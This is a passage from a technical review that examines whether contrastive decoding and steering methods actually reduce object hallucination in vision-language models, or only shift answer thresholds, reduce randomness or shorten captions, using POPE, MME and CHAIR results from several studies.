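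Yin and colleagues report a similar pattern for SID, which keeps only a few unimportant image tokens in its second run, but one of their results must be wrong. They report 79.0% accuracy on MS COCO with 23.6% "yes" answers. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model with so few "yes" answers could get at most 73.6% right.

They also give an example from outside POPE, in which the model was asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture and wrongly answered four. As they added noise to the picture, the model answered three, then two, then none, but with VCD it still answered four. They think the model had failed to connect the word "uncut" to the picture, in which case VCD would have had no language prior to subtract.

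### Two sham methods that match the gains

With greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random MS COCO questions from 87.1% to 88.6%, but lowered it on the adversarial GQA questions from 80.9% to 78.0%. It increased the share of "yes" answers on both sets. This helped on the COCO questions, where the model had answered "no" too often, but hurt on the GQA questions, where it had already answered "yes" too often.

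Yin and colleagues then built two methods that could not improve the model's vision. The first adds a request to answer "yes" if possible. The second changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a set amount $\tau$. If the two probabilities add to one, this lowers the threshold for "yes" from 50% to $(1-\tau)/2$, which is 40% when $\tau = 0.2$.

The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

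| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO random | None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| MS COCO random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| MS COCO random | SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% |
| MS COCO random | Request for "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
| MS COCO random | Close calls to "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% |
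| GQA adversarial | None | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| GQA adversarial | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 87.7% | 27.9% |
| GQA adversarial | Request for "yes" | 80.5% | 55.9% | 86.4% | 25.4% |
| GQA adversarial | Close calls to "yes" | 76.4% | 65.9% | 92.3% | 39.5% |

On the MS COCO questions, VCD raised accuracy but nearly quadrupled how often the model said an absent object was present. POPE was designed to detect this error, but the increase was not visible in the accuracy score because the model also missed fewer objects that were present.

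Turning close calls into "yes" also did better than VCD on MS COCO in all nine combinations of model and question type, using Qwen-VL and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. On the random questions above, VCD correctly answered "yes" for 1.2 points more of the present objects than this rule, but wrongly answered "yes" for 3.2 points more of the absent ones.

A matching score doesn't prove that VCD works the same way as a sham like the close-calls rule, and on some questions their scores differ. On the popular GQA questions, the close-calls rule cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy from 86.4% to 80.8%, while VCD cut it only to 85.7%. The rule's effect depends on $\tau$, so accuracy might have fallen less with a milder setting.

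Not all of Yin and colleagues' data fit their explanation that VCD helps when it brings the answers closer to an even split between "yes" and "no" and hurts when it doesn't. On the random GQA questions, VCD moved the 13-billion model's "yes" share from 45.1% to 49.7%, but accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.1%. The request for "yes" moved the share further, to 53.9%, but accuracy fell less, to 88.8%. VCD therefore seems to spoil more correct answers than a lower threshold for "yes" would on its own. It lowered accuracy for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on every version of the GQA and A-OKVQA questions.

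On MME, which also consists of yes-or-no questions, VCD lowered the perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 and the cognition score from 350 to 295. SID lowered them to 1,396 and 304. Yin and colleagues say the model's answers to MME were not skewed to begin with, so a push towards "yes" had no imbalance to correct.

### What the plausibility constraint explains

Greedy decoding shows the effect of the contrast without errors from random sampling. But many published gains are measured against direct sampling, where the plausibility constraint also helps. Yin and colleagues therefore sampled with the constraint but without the contrast. On the GQA questions, this raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points in all nine combinations of model and question type, although they report a gain of about 2.5% in their text. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 75.1% to 76.3% with the constraint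 alone, compared with 76.4% for VCD and 76.3% for SID.

The constraint alone did better than the full methods on MME. It raised the perception score from 1,282 to 1,392. VCD, which includes the constraint, reached 1,362, so adding the contrast lowered the score by about 30 points.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the push towards "yes" and the constraint account for the gains, and that these are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination. One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion. With direct sampling, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" to 49.9% of the popular GQA questions, so there was no imbalance to correct, but VCD still gained 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the constraint alone. On the adversarial version, VCD gained 2.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the constraint alone, even though it moved the answers further from an even split.

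The extra point could mean that the contrast helped the model use the image. But VCD also multiplies the original logits by $1 + a$, which makes sampling favor the more likely answer more strongly. If the two answers had equal logits in the degraded run, $a = 1$ would double the gap between their original logits. A wrong answer with a probability of 30% would then come up only 16% of the time. The constraint wouldn't affect that answer, because it removes only answers with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability.

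Greedy decoding rules this out because it always picks the leading answer, and doubling the gap between the answers' scores doesn't change which one leads. VCD lowered the same model's accuracy there, from 86.4% to 85.7% on the same popular questions. So Yin and colleagues' two factors don't fully explain the gain over sampling, but the unexplained part isn't evidence that the model sees better.

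The 86.4% also shows how weak direct sampling is as a baseline. The constraint alone reached only 81.8% on these questions, so it improved accuracy about a fifth as much as greedy decoding does.

### Whether the shift depends on the object

The sham methods show that changing the threshold could produce the gains. Bendre and colleagues tested more directly whether it does by measuring $m - m'$ for each of 9,000 MS COCO questions. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and looked at its "yes" answers, of which 3,453 were about present objects and 257 about absent ones.

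A method that suppresses hallucinations should push the 257 false "yes" answers away from "yes" more than the true ones. Bendre and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" is pushed away from "yes" more strongly than a randomly chosen true one. The AUC is 1 if every false "yes" is pushed more strongly than every true one, and 0.5 if the push is unrelated to whether the object is present.

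VCD's AUC was 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), so its shift discriminated at close to chance level. VCD pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". Increasing its strength would make this worse.

They also replaced each method's shifts with their average over all 9,000 questions, a constant that can't contain information about any particular picture. The table shows the results, with the average shifts for the "yes" answers in logits.

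| Method | AUC | Average shift, false "yes" | Average shift, true "yes" | Accuracy | Accuracy with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9% | 86.4% |

Greedy decoding alone scored 85.49%. Removing everything specific to the individual question improved VCD and SID and barely changed ICD. The best constant, +0.84, reached 86.86%. Bendre and colleagues chose it on the same questions they scored, which slightly inflates its score, but the constants in the table needed no such tuning.

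A low AUC could also mean that the test wasn't sensitive enough. To check, they built an artificial shift from a probe's estimate of whether the object was present, and its AUC was about 0.89. They then mixed small amounts of selective shift into VCD's own, and the test detected as little as 0.15 logits. VCD's average shift is 3.64 logits in size, so the test would probably have detected even a modest selective part.

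The model contains the information VCD would need. A probe can detect whether the object is present from layer 8 onwards, and the false "yes" has formed by layer 12. The difference between the clean and noisy runs averages only 0.19 logits up to that point and peaks at 17.9 in layer 19. Later layers reduce it to 3.3 at the output. Bendre and colleagues caution that the late peak doesn't by itself show that the shift is uninformed.

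SID's AUC of 0.691 deserves more credit than Bendre and colleagues give it. Its confidence interval, 0.66 to 0.72, is well above chance. SID also pushed true answers towards "yes" by 1.5 logits more than false ones, which is nearly half the typical gap of 3.16 between "yes" and "no". The paper calls the relationship too weak to be useful because the object's presence explains less than 3% of the variation in the shift. That percentage is low partly because only 7% of the "yes" answers were false. With groups of equal size, the same separation would explain roughly 11%.

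Even so, SID may not be adding visual information. Its shift, $m - m'$, includes the original gap $m$. If the model is less confident when it wrongly answers "yes", the AUC will be above 0.5 even if $m'$ is the same for every question. A fair test would compare SID's AUC with that of $m$ alone. Replacing SID's shifts with a constant also raised its accuracy, so its selectivity didn't help on these questions.

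Bendre and colleagues argue that the degraded runs still distinguish present from absent objects, so the subtraction cancels this information. This explanation fits ICD well, since ICD leaves the image intact and a probe on its second run had an AUC of 0.940. For VCD and SID, the AUCs were 0.777 and 0.799, compared with about 0.96 for the normal run at layer 8. Their degraded runs therefore lose some visual information, which should survive the subtraction, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

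The AUC test also covers only a minority of the errors, because it leaves out every question that the model answered "no". The model missed 1,047 objects that were present, about four times as many as it invented. A method could be good at finding missed objects without affecting this AUC. The comparison with a constant includes these questions, and the methods did no better there. But these results come from one model and one image collection, so they do not show that contrastive decoding can never be selective.

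The share of "yes" answers doesn't always rise. ICD lowered it slightly in the same experiment, from 41.3% to 40.0%. When Tong and colleagues reran VCD with sampling on the random MS COCO questions, their precision and recall figures imply that the share fell from 39% to 36%. Whether the share rises or falls seems to depend on how the degraded run answers in a particular set-up.

### Later methods that report gains over greedy decoding

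Proponents can reply that these tests covered only VCD, ICD and SID, and that newer methods improve on greedy decoding. One example is Positive-and-Negative Decoding (PND), from Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*. PND uses an external vision-language model, BLIP-ITM, to find the parts of the picture that are relevant to the question. It makes one version of the image features with these parts amplified and another with the most consistently relevant parts replaced by noise. It then runs the model on all three versions and combines the logits:

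$$z^{\text{PND}}_w = z_w + \alpha\,z^{\text{pos}}_w - \gamma\,z^{\text{neg}}_w.$$

A plausibility constraint then removes unlikely tokens. Because the external model helps select which image regions to focus on, a gain wouldn't necessarily mean that the original model used its own information better.

PND raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy from 83.0% to 87.3% on random questions, from 81.6% to 86.1% on popular ones and from 78.5% to 84.0% on adversarial ones. Jiang and colleagues describe the baseline as greedy decoding, but Yin and colleagues got 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% with greedy decoding of the same model on MS COCO, within half a point of PND's scores. PND's baseline is slightly below even the 83.6%, 82.4% and 80.2% that Yin and colleagues got with direct sampling. The two papers may have used different image collections, but the apparent gain could come entirely from a weak baseline.

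Jiang and colleagues don't report the share of "yes" answers, but it can be calculated from their precision and recall. On balanced questions, it equals recall divided by twice the precision. On the adversarial questions, the share fell from 43.5% to 42.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 53.3% to 48.8% for InstructBLIP-7B. Both models also missed fewer present objects and said "yes" to fewer absent ones. InstructBLIP recognised 81.0% of the present objects, up from 78.9%, and said "yes" to 16.6% of the absent ones, down from 27.6%.

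Changing the threshold alone reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other, but replacing sampling with greedy decoding can reduce both. For LLaVA-1.5, PND's error rates on the adversarial questions are close to those implied by Yin and colleagues' greedy result.

The InstructBLIP result is harder to explain away. PND scored 82.2% on the adversarial questions, compared with 74.4% for the unmodified model in the original POPE experiments, though the prompts and settings may have differed. Some of the LLaVA-1.5 figures are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues' precision and recall for PND on random questions would give an accuracy of about 94% on a balanced set, not the reported 87%.

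Testing the parts of PND separately doesn't settle whether scores rise because the model sees better. Adding only the amplified run raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial questions from 78.5% to 83.1%, which is most of the full gain. But if the baseline used sampling, adding a second set of similar logits would make the model pick its most likely answer more often, even if the amplification did nothing.

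PND's gains on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, are small. Accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 86.5% to 87.3%, or about 22 more correct answers out of 3,000. The total score on four MME subtasks rose from 638 to 668, and half of that gain came from questions about position. Each subtask has only 60 questions, and one more correct answer can add five points, so the 30-point gain could come from six more correct answers.

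*SDCD* (2026), another recent contrastive method, has a similar baseline problem. It reports 85.9% on the random MS COCO questions for LLaVA-1.5, up from 82.9%, but both figures are below Yin and colleagues' greedy score. In one case, recall rose by about 7.5 points to 72.1% while precision stayed high, which the paper describes as correcting the model's tendency to answer "no" too often. That would be useful if the model had been too cautious, but a lower threshold for answering "yes" might achieve the same.

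Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, do report the share of "yes" answers, and they use greedy decoding as their baseline. Their method applies the model's output step to the hidden state of every layer and answers from the layer with the lowest energy, defined as

$$E = -\log \sum_w e^{z_w}.$$

The intervention chooses the layer whose logits are largest overall. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.82%, and the distance from an even split of "yes" and "no" fell by 8.81%. If both figures are percentage points and the answers moved in only one direction, about three quarters of the changed answers were corrections. Accuracy did improve, but rebalancing the answers could have produced the gain.

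The choice of degraded input also matters. In the same paper, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to most of the GQA questions when given no image, whereas Yin and colleagues found that noise made it answer "no" more often. Subtracting a run without an image should therefore push the model towards "no", the opposite of VCD's effect.

Contrastive decoding might be more selective if a separate signal controlled when it was applied. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* trains a classifier to detect hallucinations and uses it to guide the subtraction. The paper highlights the method's ability to deny absent objects, and the gains extended to A-OKVQA and GQA although the classifier was trained on MS COCO. The largest F1 gain, 23 points, was a 33% improvement, which implies a baseline of about 70. Answering "yes" to every question would score 66.7, so a better threshold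 alone could have raised that baseline a great deal.

### Questions with more than two answers

A general preference for "yes" can't raise scores on questions with no "yes" option. In *CONCOR*'s five-option test, described earlier, VCD slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy, while SID and AvisC each raised it by more than 10 points. The VCD result supports the sceptics, but the SID and AvisC results are the best evidence against extending the sceptics' conclusion to all contrastive methods. A preference for certain answer positions could still affect scores on such a test.

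Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, tested nine models with greedy decoding on naming dishes and answering blind people's questions about their photographs. They conclude that the contrast between the images is the main reason wrong answers get corrected. However, their main breakdown compares a modified version of VCD with ordinary VCD. Both contain this contrast, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the contrast improves on plain greedy decoding.

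They also found a problem much like the push towards "yes". When told to answer "unknown" if they couldn't tell, the models usually followed this instruction more strongly on the degraded image, because they could see less. Subtracting the degraded-image run then made "unknown" less likely even when it was the right answer.

Their solution separates the instruction from the contrast. Let $g_w$ be the log-probability of a token with the original image and the instruction to abstain, and let $c_w$ and $r_w$ be its log-probabilities without that instruction, for the original and degraded images. The new score is

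$$g_w + \alpha\,(c_w - r_w).$$

The instruction keeps its full effect, and $\alpha$ controls only the visual contrast. On the blind people's questions, this version of VCD outscored every method without the separation on all nine models. The score rewards both correct answers and justified abstentions. So at least part of the bias from a degraded run is avoidable.

### The measurement that would settle the dispute

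Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested attention reweighting or activation steering. The POPE gains reported earlier for PAI, CAAC, Revis and TLVS were not compared with the effect of a request for "yes" or a constant shift, so the same doubt applies to them. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer to such a comparison. It reports a gain of 94.66 points on MME for LLaVA-1.5 and compares choosing a steering vector for each input with using a fixed one. This tests whether the choice of vector helps, but the fixed vector can't serve as a sham control because steering with a fixed vector is itself one of the disputed methods.

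Signal detection theory offers a way to separate better vision from a different threshold. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses it to score yes-or-no answers about whether two photographs show the same animal. With $H$ as the share of true cases that the model affirms and $F$ as the share of false cases that it affirms, the sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve (here $z$ is not a logit). A model that affirms both equally often has a $d'$ of zero, however often it answers "yes". A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy on balanced questions, and 2 to about 84%. The bias towards either answer is a separate number, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$, which is negative for a model that prefers "yes".

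For the random MS COCO questions in the table of sham methods, $d'$ is about 2.75 for greedy decoding, 2.67 for turning close calls into "yes" and 2.46 for VCD. VCD raised accuracy but made the model worse at telling present objects from absent ones. On the adversarial GQA questions, VCD left $d'$ almost unchanged, at 1.74 compared with 1.77 without it.

Revis, the steering method that removes the language prior from its vector, shows a similar pattern. As noted earlier, it made Qwen2.5-VL-7B say yes more often on the adversarial questions, both for objects that were present and for objects that were absent. Those yes rates give a $d'$ of about 2.4 without Revis and 2.3 with it, so the model recognised more of the present objects but did not get better at telling present objects from absent ones.

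Small differences in $d'$ call for caution, because changing the threshold can also change $d'$ unless the model's confidence follows two normal curves of equal width. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this in language models that judge texts and found that changes meant to affect only the models' bias also changed $d'$, by 0.14 on average. The drop for VCD on MS COCO is about twice that, but the differences on GQA and for Revis are smaller.

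The most reliable measurement would avoid this assumption by comparing the methods at every threshold. Researchers would record the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" on each question, with and without the intervention. They would then add a range of constants to both sets of gaps and plot how often the model answers "Yes" for present objects against how often it does so for absent ones. If the two curves coincide, the intervention has only moved the threshold. If the intervention produces more correct "Yes" answers at the same rate of false ones, the model has become better at telling present objects from absent ones. Repeating the test on pairs of photographs that differ only in whether someone has erased the object would show whether the improvement comes from the image, because both photographs would share the same question and language prior.

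## Whether captions become more accurate or only shorter and less random

A method can lower CHAIR scores, which count absent objects in captions, without making the model use the picture better. It can make the choice of words less random, end the caption sooner, or name fewer objects in a caption of the same length. Lower CHAIR scores may still look like better evidence of grounding than POPE gains, because captions have no yes-or-no answer and a push towards "yes" cannot help a model write them.

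Suppose every object a model names has a 10% chance of being absent from the image, whatever else the caption mentions. A caption that names six objects then has a $1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$ chance of containing at least one error, while a caption that names three has a 27% chance. Halving the number of objects would lower CHAIR-S by 20 points without making the model more accurate about any of them. CHAIR-I would stay at 10%. With real captions, CHAIR-I usually falls too as captions get shorter, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description.

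### Less random captions

Direct sampling gives a model many chances to make a mistake in a long caption. If the probability of naming an absent object is 2% at each of 20 points in the text, about a third of sampled captions will name at least one. Captions produced by greedy decoding will name none, as long as some other word is always more probable.

The plausibility constraint prevents only some of these errors. When the most likely word has a probability of 50%, the usual threshold of $b = 0.1$ removes every word below 5%, including the absent object. But when probability is spread over many words and the most likely one has only 15%, the cut-off is 1.5% and the absent object can still be chosen.

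To measure how much this matters, Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 MS COCO photographs in detail, with a generous limit of 1,024 tokens. The table shows CHAIR-S in percent. VCD and SID sampled from the contrasted probabilities with the constraint in place.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
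| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. The constraint alone achieved about half of greedy decoding's improvement on LLaVA-1.5 and more than 90% of it on the two newer models. VCD includes the same constraint but did about four or five points worse than the constraint alone on all three models, so the contrast cancelled most or all of the constraint's benefit. A stricter threshold of $b = 0.2$ improved VCD slightly, to 56.2% on LLaVA-1.5 and 25.1% on Qwen2.5-VL.

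Bendre and colleagues say the constraint pushes sampling towards greedy decoding. In open-ended text, this is only partly true at the usual threshold of $b = 0.1$. They measured the overlap between two answers as the fraction of their distinct tokens that appear in both. For LLaVA-1.5, the overlap between sampled and greedy answers was 0.34 without the constraint, 0.41 with $b = 0.1$ and 0.97 with $b = 1$. They note that text sampled at $b = 0.1$ is closer to the greedy answer than to another sampled answer, but this was already true without the constraint (0.34 compared with 0.28).

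The contrastive runs in the table used sampling, so they can't show how the contrast affects greedy captions. Yin and colleagues tested this by using greedy decoding with and without the contrast. VCD raised CHAIR-S from 21.6% to 25.4% and CHAIR-I from 7.2% to 8.1%, and SID raised them to 24.9% and 7.5%. Scores on NoCaps, a captioning benchmark with many objects outside the MS COCO categories, fell from 83.8 to 81.2 with VCD and to 81.9 with SID. With sampling, the constraint alone lowered CHAIR-S from 23.2% to 22.4%, while VCD raised it to 25.8%.

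Greedy captions seem to hallucinate less than sampled ones without saying less. In the paper that introduced MESA, the steering method with a learned corruption, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding and with five kinds of random sampling. Greedy decoding had the lowest CHAIR-S, at 48.8% compared with 50.6% to 52.8%. Its captions were about as long as the sampled ones, and its recall of 77.7% was near the top of their range. Less randomness therefore does make captions more accurate, but greedy decoding provides that improvement without a contrastive method.

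### Random noise in place of the contrast

Bendre and colleagues also kept the constraint but replaced the amount VCD adds to each logit with a random number drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. If the contrast contained useful information about the image, this replacement should have made the captions worse.

On LLaVA-1.5, the random numbers gave a CHAIR-S of 51.4% and a CHAIR-I of 14.1%, compared with 57.2% and 17.4% for VCD. The same test for SID gave almost equal scores, 51.5% with random numbers and 51.8% with the real contrast. Each figure is an average over three runs.

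This doesn't mean that noise reduces hallucination, because the random numbers for VCD had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, too small to change most choices between a likely and an unlikely word. Their mean has no effect, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result should therefore have been close to the 53.4% from the constraint alone. It was two points better, and this apparent gain is a warning about how far these scores can drift without any real improvement.

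The paper concludes that the contrast carries no signal specific to hallucination. VCD's contrast did more harm than random noise of about the same overall size. One possible reason is that Bendre and colleagues matched the noise to all ten leading candidates at every step, including those for words such as "the" and "of", which hardly depend on the picture, so the average may understate how much VCD disturbs object words. A control with separate noise levels for object words and other words would test that.

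### Does the contrast favour hallucinated words?

Bendre and colleagues also checked whether the contrast raised or lowered the logits of the object words that the models wrote. With VCD on LLaVA-1.5, it raised the logits of 66.5% of the hallucinated words and 61.1% of the real ones. For every method and every model, it raised the logits of more than half of the hallucinated words, which appears to be the opposite of what contrastive decoding should do.

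Some of this is a selection effect, because raising a word's logit makes the model more likely to write it. Suppose a coin toss picks one of two equally likely words, and the contrast adds 1 to that word's logit and subtracts 1 from the other's. Sampling will then pick the raised word 88% of the time. In a count of written words, the contrast would seem to favour whatever the model wrote, even though the coin toss is unrelated to the picture.

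The paper's appendix repeats the count for all object words among the top ten candidates, whether or not the model wrote them. The table shows the percentage of words that each contrast raised.

| Model | Method | Hallucinated, written | Hallucinated, all candidates | Real, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VCD | 66.5 | 49.7 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ICD | 69.0 | 63.8 | 59.3 |
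| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SID | 51.1 | 38.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VCD | 51.1 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ICD | 53.9 | 49.8 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SID | 61.3 | 51.9 | 58.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | VCD | 68.3 | 45.9 | 45.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | ICD | 61.5 | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | SID | 87.6 | 56.2 | 66.0 |

When all candidates are counted, the share of hallucinated words that the contrast raised is lower in every row and exceeds half in only three of the nine. So the claim that contrastive decoding amplifies hallucinated words more often than it suppresses them doesn't hold up, although Bendre and colleagues say this wider count reproduces their finding.

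Their weaker claim, that the contrast treats real and hallucinated words alike, holds up for VCD and ICD. On average, VCD's adjustment favoured real objects over hallucinated ones by 0.05 logits on LLaVA-1.5 and slightly favoured hallucinated ones on the other two models.

SID's adjustment, by contrast, favoured real objects over hallucinated ones by 0.70 logits on LLaVA-1.5, 0.34 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.66 on InternVL3. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so this advantage is enough to help even on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, where SID raised most words for both real and hallucinated objects. Bendre and colleagues count only LLaVA-1.5 as showing the intended pattern because of those increases. The advantage for real objects agrees with the earlier POPE result, in which SID was the most selective of the three methods.

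However, SID's selectivity did not reliably improve the captions. Compared with the constraint alone, SID lowered CHAIR-S by 1.6 points on LLaVA-1.5 but raised it by 6.1 on Qwen2.5-VL and 3.5 on InternVL3. The averages pool words from different points in different captions, so they don't show whether the real word became more likely relative to the hallucinated one when both were candidates for the same position.

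### Why papers disagree about VCD's captions

Other papers report anything from a modest benefit to serious harm. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares VCD with its own method, which corrects the image encoder's output before applying a contrast. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) tests VCD with several limits on caption length. The table shows CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5, except possibly for the results from Yin and colleagues, who don't say which of their three models wrote the captions.

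| Experiment | Baseline decoding | VCD decoding | CHAIR-S, baseline → VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Shi and colleagues | Sampling | Sampling | 48.8% → 46.8% |
| Bendre and colleagues | Sampling | Sampling | 57.4% → 57.2% |
| Yin and colleagues | Sampling | Sampling | 23.2% → 25.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | Greedy | Greedy | 21.6% → 25.4% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Greedy | Sampling | 48.8% → 56.3% |
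| Sandhu and colleagues, 64 tokens | Greedy | Not stated | 28.0% → 29.0% |
| Sandhu and colleagues, 128 tokens | Greedy | Not stated | 51.3% → 51.0% |

The length limit explains much of the spread in the baselines. When Sandhu and colleagues raised the limit from 64 to 128 tokens, with the same photographs and prompt, the unmodified model's CHAIR-S rose from 28.0% to 51.3%. Its CHAIR-I rose from 10.7% to 17.9%, which confirms that objects named later are more often wrong.

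Yin and colleagues' scores are so low that their captions were probably short, though they state neither the prompt nor the length limit. Short captions would also explain why sampling instead of greedy decoding worsened their scores by only 1.6 points, compared with 7.4 for Bendre and colleagues, since a short caption has fewer words in which sampling can introduce an error.

The choice of baseline explains the worst result for VCD. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared sampled VCD captions with greedy captions from the unmodified model, and VCD was 7.5 points worse. Bendre and colleagues found almost exactly the same difference between sampling and greedy decoding without contrastive decoding.

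When VCD and the baseline used the same kind of decoding, VCD's effect on CHAIR-S ranged from a 2.0-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. With 500 captions, a CHAIR-S near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these results shows a clear benefit for LLaVA-1.5.

InstructBLIP is the main exception. Huang, Shi and colleagues report that VCD lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIR-S from 54.6% to 44.0% and its CHAIR-I from 24.8% to 13.6%. The baseline used sampling, so the plausibility constraint may account for much of the drop, but they didn't test it alone. The same caution applies to SHIELD itself, which lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 48.8% to 36.6%. Its plausibility threshold is 0.35, much stricter than the usual 0.1, so its sampling is considerably less random than the baseline's.

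Ratings by language models are inconclusive. In *SHIELD*, GPT-4o rated the correctness of LLaVA-1.5's answers on LLaVA-Bench at 5.5 with VCD and 4.9 without it, and it also rated the answers with VCD as more detailed. Yin and colleagues found no gain on LLaVA-Bench, where VCD scored 64.2 compared with 64.3 for direct sampling, and 64.6 compared with 65.7 for greedy decoding.

### Captions that end sooner or use different words

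Steering methods usually keep greedy decoding, so randomness doesn't explain their gains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore examined length and vocabulary. They had models describe 1,000 MS COCO photographs in at most 512 tokens each. VTI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S by about 8 points but also made the captions 19% shorter.

To find out why, they gave the model the same captions with and without VTI and recorded its logits at each position. They looked at the end-of-text token, which the model outputs to finish its answer, and calculated

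$$\text{margin}_t = \max_{y \ne \text{end}} z_t(y) - z_t(\text{end}),$$

where $z_t(y)$ is the logit of token $y$ at position $t$. The caption ends under greedy decoding when the margin falls below zero. VTI's margin was lower throughout the caption, even though the preceding text was identical. The steering vector therefore makes the model more inclined to stop, whatever it is describing. Stronger steering produced fewer hallucinations and shorter captions together.

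Shortening might account for all of VTI's improvement on LLaVA-1.5. In Sandhu and colleagues' tests, lowering the limit from 128 to 80 tokens shortened the unmodified model's captions from 84.2 to 60.8 words and reduced CHAIR-S by 14.8 points, or about 0.6 points per word. VTI shortened captions from 98.7 to 80.3. If those lengths are in words, the same rate would give a reduction of about 12 points, more than the 8 that VTI achieved. This estimate is rough because the rate may differ for longer captions and because a caption that ends naturally differs from one cut off by a limit.

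Nullu, which removes a subspace from the model's weights, barely changed caption length but did change the vocabulary. Word frequencies normally follow Zipf's law, declining steadily from the most common words to the rarest. Nullu made this decline less steep, so the model used common words less and rare words more.

This can affect CHAIR directly because it recognises only the words on its list. If a model replaces a listed name with an unusual one, CHAIR no longer counts the object, whether real or invented. The slight fall in recall with Nullu on LLaVA-1.5 would fit this explanation, but the model may simply have mentioned fewer real objects.

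VCD is a clearer example of a caption score that improves because the captions contain less. On Qwen-VL, it lowered CHAIR-S only slightly, from 38.7% to 37.6%, while recall fell from 72.7% to 64.9% and average length from 82.4 to 71.3.

### A trained adapter that makes captions much shorter

Sandhu and colleagues' own method reduced hallucination much more, but it involves training, so it isn't purely an inference-time intervention. They looked for attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words. They switched off heads one at a time, measured the effect on the probability of hallucinated words, and kept the 32 with the largest effect.

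Sandhu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, for these heads only. In each training example, the preferred answer was a human caption from MS COCO and the rejected answer was a hallucinated caption from the model. The human captions are much shorter than the model's, so the training also rewarded brevity, as the researchers acknowledge.

At inference time, a separate controller calculates the share $g$ of the 32 heads' attention that goes to the image. When $g$ is below 0.08, it adds $10\,(g - 0.08)$ to the logits of all object words. This penalty is at most 0.8, which cuts the odds of an object word by a little over half. It applies equally to real and absent objects, so the controller works partly by making the model less likely to name any object.

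In the main test, on 400 photographs, the adapter and controller together lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 23.0%. Average length fell from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. Sandhu and colleagues then gave both versions the same token limit:

| Limit | Version | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | Unmodified | 28.0% | 10.7% | 49.5 |
| 64 tokens | Controller only | 26.8% | 10.5% | 49.3 |
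| 64 tokens | Adapter and controller | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.9 |
| 128 tokens | Unmodified | 51.3% | 17.9% | 84.2 |
| 128 tokens | Controller only | 49.3% | 17.3% | 83.9 |
| 128 tokens | Adapter and controller | 21.5% | 9.2% | 43.7 |

With the 64-token limit, CHAIR-S still fell by 23%, from 0.280 to 0.215. Sandhu and colleagues correctly take this as evidence that the reduction isn't just an effect of the limit. But the captions were still 44% shorter than the unmodified model's, so the comparison doesn't control for length. CHAIR-I fell by only 1.6 points and stayed within the unmodified model's 95% confidence interval (8.6% to 12.7%).

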